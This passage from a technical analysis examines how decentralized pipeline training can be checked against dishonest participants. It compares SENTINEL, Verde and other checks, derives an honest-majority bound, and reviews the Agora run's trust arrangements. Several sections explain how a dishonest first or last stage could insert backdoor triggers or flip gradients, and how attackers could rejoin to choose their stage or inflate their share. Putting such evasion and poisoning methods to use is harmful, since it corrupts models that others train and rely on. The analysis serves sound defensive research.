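Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that only a few companies control the hardware designs. They expect new chips built specifically for verification to take six to ten years. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much existing trusted hardware slows pipeline training, so its overhead can't yet be compared with that of duplication or SENTINEL.

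### What each check can catch

Checking a worker's output can't show whether the worker secretly reads the data it processes, and some checks give workers more data to read. In the design by Lu and colleagues, each stage also receives the output of the stage two places before it, and earlier activations are often easier to turn back into text. IOTA keeps the data its machines handle in a globally accessible database. Verde needs a second worker to process the same text. Of the methods in the table, only trusted hardware also restricts what the machine's owner can read.

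| Check | False messages | Altered weights | Silent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated layers | Yes, unless neighbouring stages collude | Only if the checker updates its copy independently | No |
| Random spot checks | Only in the sampled work, and only if the error exceeds the tolerance | Only changes made while a validator is watching | No |
| Verde | Yes, if at least one worker doing the job is honest | Yes, from an agreed starting point | No |
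| SENTINEL | Most disruptive ones, but not sign-flipped activation gradients | Probably not, if the change is gradual | No |
| Krum or Bulyan | No | Only if the change shows up in the values that replicas average | No |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes, but far too slow today | Yes, if the proof covers every weight update | No |
| Trusted hardware | Yes, while the protection holds | Yes, while the protection holds | Yes, while the protection holds |

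## Which participants still have to be trusted

Every defence against dishonest machines relies on somebody being honest. A trust assumption is a statement of who must be honest and what they have to do. A defence can't enforce its trust assumptions, and when one of them is false, its guarantees no longer hold, often without any visible sign.

### What each method assumes

Federated averaging with a robust rule mainly assumes that the server combines the updates correctly and that more than half of the participants are honest. A dishonest server could replace the model with any other. Gorbunov and colleagues replace the server with a protocol in which the machines check one another, but the protocol still requires an honest majority. Neither version requires any particular participant to be honest.

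Pipeline defences assume more, and some of their assumptions concern particular machines.

| Assumption | Federated averaging with a robust rule | Duplicated layers (Lu and colleagues) | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted centre | A server or an agreed protocol | A server that relays every message | Verifier nodes between the stages |
| Machines that must be honest | None in particular | First and last stages | First and last stages |
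| Limit on attackers | Fewer than half of all machines, or less for some rules | One stage | Fewer than half of the replicas in every stage |
| Honest start | Not needed | Not needed | 1,000 steps in the main experiments |

SENTINEL also assumes that workers behave honestly when they average their weight gradients, unless the organiser adds a robust rule there.

The verifiers need at least as much trust as a federated server. Every activation passes through them, so a dishonest operator could try to reconstruct the training text. Verifiers can also replace activation gradients and ban workers, so that operator could corrupt training and blame someone else. Dolatabadi and colleagues expect the organiser to run the verifiers. They say volunteers could do so only with proper authentication, which they leave to future work. A volunteer whose identity has been confirmed could still be dishonest.

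Dolatabadi and colleagues defend assuming an honest start by pointing out that organisers commonly stabilise a run on their own machines before opening it. In their example, the organiser starts training a 40-layer model on 40 of its own machines, one per layer. Volunteers then add seven more sets of 40, leaving the organiser with 12.5 per cent of the 320 machines. Although that share is small, the organiser still needs enough hardware to train the whole model alone, if slowly.

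### What a dishonest end stage could do

A curious owner of the first or last stage could read the training data without reconstructing anything from activations.

A dishonest first stage could also replace the training text. It could insert examples that contain a backdoor trigger and then run its layers correctly, so that its activations were correct for the text it had chosen. A verifier that compares activations with their usual values would probably not flag them. A verifier that repeats the stage's work could detect the change only if it had its own copy of the original text.

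The last stage decides what counts as a correct prediction. In the three-weight model used earlier, the prediction is 3 and the correct output is 2. If the last stage uses 4 as the correct output instead, the error changes from 1 to −1, and the three weight gradients become −1.5, −1 and −6 instead of 1.5, 1 and 6. All three machines then change their weights in the wrong direction, although every later calculation is correct. Organisers rely on the loss to notice sabotage, but the loss is 0.5 in both cases, so it would look normal even if reported accurately. A dishonest last stage could also report a false loss.

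A federated participant chooses the training text and the answers and computes the loss, but only for its own copy of the model. It can influence everyone else only through one update, which a robust aggregation rule can discount. In a pipeline, whoever runs an end stage has these powers over every microbatch that passes through it. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily get around the checks on the stages in between if the end stages weren't run by honest participants.

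### One bad machine in a chain

Suppose one machine in ten is malicious, and an organiser picks 12 at random for a pipeline with one machine per stage. The chance that at least one of them is malicious is

$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 0.72 .$$

If the same 12 machines trained full copies of the model, a median of their updates would lose its guarantee only if at least six were malicious. The chance of that is about 1 in 1,850. The pipeline's 72 per cent risk would fall to 5 per cent only if no more than about one machine in 235 were malicious.

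Replicas make an honest majority in every stage more likely. The table still uses 12 stages, with one in ten participants malicious.

| Replicas per stage | Chance that attackers have a majority in at least one stage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 9 | 1% |

In SENTINEL, an honest majority in a stage keeps the running average close to what honest workers send. An honest majority doesn't protect a stage by itself, because replicas that process different text can't reject a false activation by majority vote. One attacker in a stage of nine can still corrupt the microbatches it handles until a verifier catches it.

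### The honest-majority lemma

Dolatabadi and colleagues calculate how many malicious machines a pipeline can contain if the organiser assigns machines to stages at random. There are $p$ stages with $d$ replicas each, and $b$ of the $dp$ machines are malicious. The organiser accepts a probability $\epsilon$ that some stage will lack an honest majority. The derivation has four steps:

1. Treat each machine as malicious with probability $q = b/(dp)$. A stage then has $qd$ malicious machines on average.
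2. Apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often a sum of random values lands far above its average. The chance that at least half of a stage's machines are malicious is at most $e^{-2d(1/2-q)^2}$.
3. Multiply by $p$ to get an upper limit on the chance that this happens in any stage.
4. Require the result to be at most $\epsilon$ and solve for $b$.

This gives

$$b \le \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}} .$$

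The first term is half of all the machines, which is the limit for a federated median. The second term is a safety margin in case attackers cluster in one stage.

With seven stages of 40 replicas and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is $140 - 80.1 = 59.9$, so the organiser can tolerate 59 malicious machines out of 280, or 21 per cent. For the 16 stages of eight replicas in the paper's main experiments, with $\epsilon = 0.05$, the limit is $64 - 76.9 = -12.9$. Because this is negative, the lemma provides no guarantee. With 16 stages, the limit is positive only if each stage has at least 12 replicas. The limit is also negative for the paper's example of a 40-layer model with eight replicas of each layer.

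The lemma's limit is lower than necessary because steps 2 and 3 both use upper bounds instead of exact probabilities. By exact count, the organiser could tolerate 12 malicious machines out of 128 in the 16 stages of eight machines, with the same 95 per cent confidence. For five stages of 16 machines, like Agora's middle stages, the exact limit is 19, whereas the lemma gives nine.

Even the exact limits are far below the number of attackers in SENTINEL's hardest tests. Dolatabadi and colleagues put three malicious workers in each of the 13 open stages, or 39 among 104. Three per stage is the only split of 39 attackers that leaves every stage with an honest majority, and random assignment would produce it less than once in a million attempts. The tests therefore show how SENTINEL performs when every stage has an honest majority, but they don't show that random assignment would produce those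 majorities.

Dolatabadi and colleagues assume that 25 to 37.5 per cent of participants are malicious, and defend this by listing eight earlier studies that used between 19 and 47 per cent. Those studies concern attacks on averaged gradients, where only the total number of attackers matters. In a pipeline, the attackers' positions matter too, so the same percentage is a stronger assumption.

The lemma also covers only one assignment. In an open run, every arrival or departure can change which stages have an honest majority. Agora's contributors joined 669 times, and extending the derivation to that many assignments gives a negative limit for stages of 16.

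### How attackers can choose their stage

Random assignment protects a pipeline only if attackers have to accept the stage they are given. An attacker could keep each machine that lands in the target stage, withdraw the others and have them rejoin for another draw. With five open stages, placing eight machines in one chosen stage would take about 40 draws on average. The organiser could give each participant a permanent stage, but an attacker who created a new identity would get a new draw.

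Agora's Authorizer, the service that admits machines, assigns them to stages that need capacity instead of at random. This keeps the pipeline fast but makes the assignment more predictable. An attacker who knew which stage was short of machines could join at that moment. The attacker might even have caused the shortage by withdrawing machines from that stage.

Fake identities in Agora still needed real hardware, because Avraham and colleagues required a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a fast connection. Dolatabadi and colleagues quote $1.21 an hour for a rented 24 GB worker. At that price, eight machines would cost about $9,300 for Agora's 40 days. This estimate is rough because Agora accepted only certain cards, but a determined attacker could probably afford the hardware.

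The shortage of places may have been a bigger obstacle. Agora had only about 60 places and rejected 99.98 per cent of 3.3 million join requests, mostly because the run was full. Clients that eventually got in waited a median of 5.8 hours. However, 106 of the 208 admitted clients, counted by internet address, got in again later, so an attacker who kept rejoining would not have stood out.

Pluralis ran four of the 16 machines in a typical middle stage, so an attacker would have needed eight of the 12 contributor places to control half the machines. If the Authorizer had assigned 60 contributors at random, up to 20 could have been malicious and there would still have been a 95 per cent chance, by exact count, that all five stages had an honest majority.

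An attacker's share of the machines can understate its influence, because Agora sent more microbatches to faster workers. A worker that returns random numbers instead of doing the computation can reply sooner than an honest one. If it appeared three times as fast as each of 15 honest replicas, it would receive 17 per cent of the stage's microbatches instead of 6 per cent.

### Agora's security arrangements

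The Authorizer checks that a new machine has adequate hardware, is reachable by other machines, and is running an unmodified copy of the software. It then issues a signed credential, which machines show one another when they connect. Credentials expire quickly, so Pluralis can exclude a machine by refusing to renew its credential.

These measures keep out strangers and help Pluralis ban known cheats, but they don't show whether an admitted machine's activations are correct. The software check comes closest, but the contributor controls the computer that runs the software, and could in principle present the genuine package and then run a different program. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the operator has no direct way to confirm that a contributor is doing its assigned work. Some safeguards also run on the contributor's machine, including a monitor that shuts a worker down if its gradients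 contain invalid values. A dishonest contributor could disable that monitor.

Only Pluralis' machines averaged the replicas' weights. Avraham and colleagues chose this arrangement for reliability, but it also stopped contributors from tampering with the averages that others received. A contributor could still send bad weights, and might have been able to increase their influence by overstating how many sequences it had processed. The average gives more influence to workers that have processed more sequences, and in the published algorithm each worker keeps its own count. If one of 16 equally fast replicas claimed ten times its true number, its share of the average would rise from 6 to 40 per cent. Pluralis could prevent this by comparing the claims with the trainers' records, but the paper does not describe such a check.

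Pluralis filled most of the trusted positions that SENTINEL needs. It ran the first and last stages and trained alone for the first 5,000 steps. Its public dashboard also listed all the trainers, the machines that relayed messages between stages, as its own. But the verification was missing, and Pluralis' *Overview* still listed it as future work in May 2026. As of November 2026, its *Training Architecture* page doesn't mention any check on the contents of activations either.

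The run also relied on Pluralis for much of its computing power. The dashboard showed the company's share as 92 per cent on 19 May 2026, when contributors were only beginning to join. Between steps 20,000 and 30,000, the first and last stages had 30 per cent of the total capacity, according to figures from Avraham and colleagues. If the company's 20 machines in the middle stages were as powerful as those in the first and last stages, its total share was about 56 per cent. Outsiders owned most of the machines in each middle stage, but they probably supplied less than half of the run's computing power.

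### Direct routing between workers

The trainers that relayed Agora's messages could have hosted SENTINEL's verifiers. They also kept the activations for the backward pass, so Pluralis briefly had a trusted copy of every stage's input and output, which a checker needs to repeat a sample of the work.

In the newer design, workers send activations directly to one another, which avoids the delay that a trainer added at every boundary. According to Pluralis' *Training Architecture*, machines in the first stage now take text from their assigned portions of the dataset. Pluralis runs a central Metadata Store, which holds signed records of each machine's address and progress but doesn't carry activations. The signatures prove who wrote a record but not that it is true.

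Besides removing the natural place for verifiers, the change has first-stage machines collect the loss reports and publish the training metrics, so a dishonest one could do more damage. The page does not specify who runs the end stages. Each worker also keeps its own copy of its input, so if two neighbours disagreed about what one had sent the other, Pluralis would have no independent record unless workers also signed their activations.

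Pluralis could run verifiers on its own machines within each stage to check whatever they received. But the sender now chooses the recipient, so a dishonest worker that recognised Pluralis' machines could send them correct activations and send false ones to other contributors. It could also pass microbatches to an accomplice in the next stage, which could defeat a check that relies on neighbours being independent.

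### Open runs, single owners and consortia

The assumptions are easier to meet when the organiser knows who owns the machines.

| Assumption | Open run | One owner renting machines | Consortium of known institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest first and last stages | Only if a trusted organiser runs them | The owner can run them | Members have to agree who runs them |
| Trusted verifiers | Only if a trusted organiser runs them | The owner can run them | Members have to agree who runs them |
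| Honest start | The organiser needs hardware for one whole pipeline | The owner needs the same | Members can pool their hardware |
| Honest majority in every stage | Uncertain, because one person can use many identities | Depends on how many independent companies supply the machines | Yes, if most members are honest and each stage has a balanced mix of them |

An open run can meet the first three assumptions only by relying on its organiser, so everyone must still trust the organiser. Federated averaging can avoid this more easily. The protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues needs no trusted organiser, although it needs public training data and some way to make fake identities hard to create.

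A single owner can run the end stages and the verifiers, and can decide where every rented machine goes. The remaining risk comes from the companies that supply the machines. The 72 per cent figure assumes that each machine is honest or dishonest independently of the others. If one company supplies all 12, they are likely to be honest or dishonest together, and extra replicas from that company add no protection against it. Renting each stage's replicas from several companies would reduce this risk. The owner can also rent identical graphics cards, which makes exact repetition cheaper.

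Institutions that know one another can't easily register twice, and they can punish cheating through contracts. They can also place their machines deliberately instead of at random. If five institutions each supply one replica of every stage and two of them are dishonest, three of the five replicas in every stage are honest, so the pipeline tolerates as many dishonest members as a federated median would.

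This arrangement gives every institution a copy of every stage, so each one has the complete model and can receive the activations at every stage boundary. That may be acceptable if the institutions plan to share the model and their training text is public. If each institution ran only one stage, none would hold the full weights, but a single dishonest institution would control a whole stage that had no honest replica.
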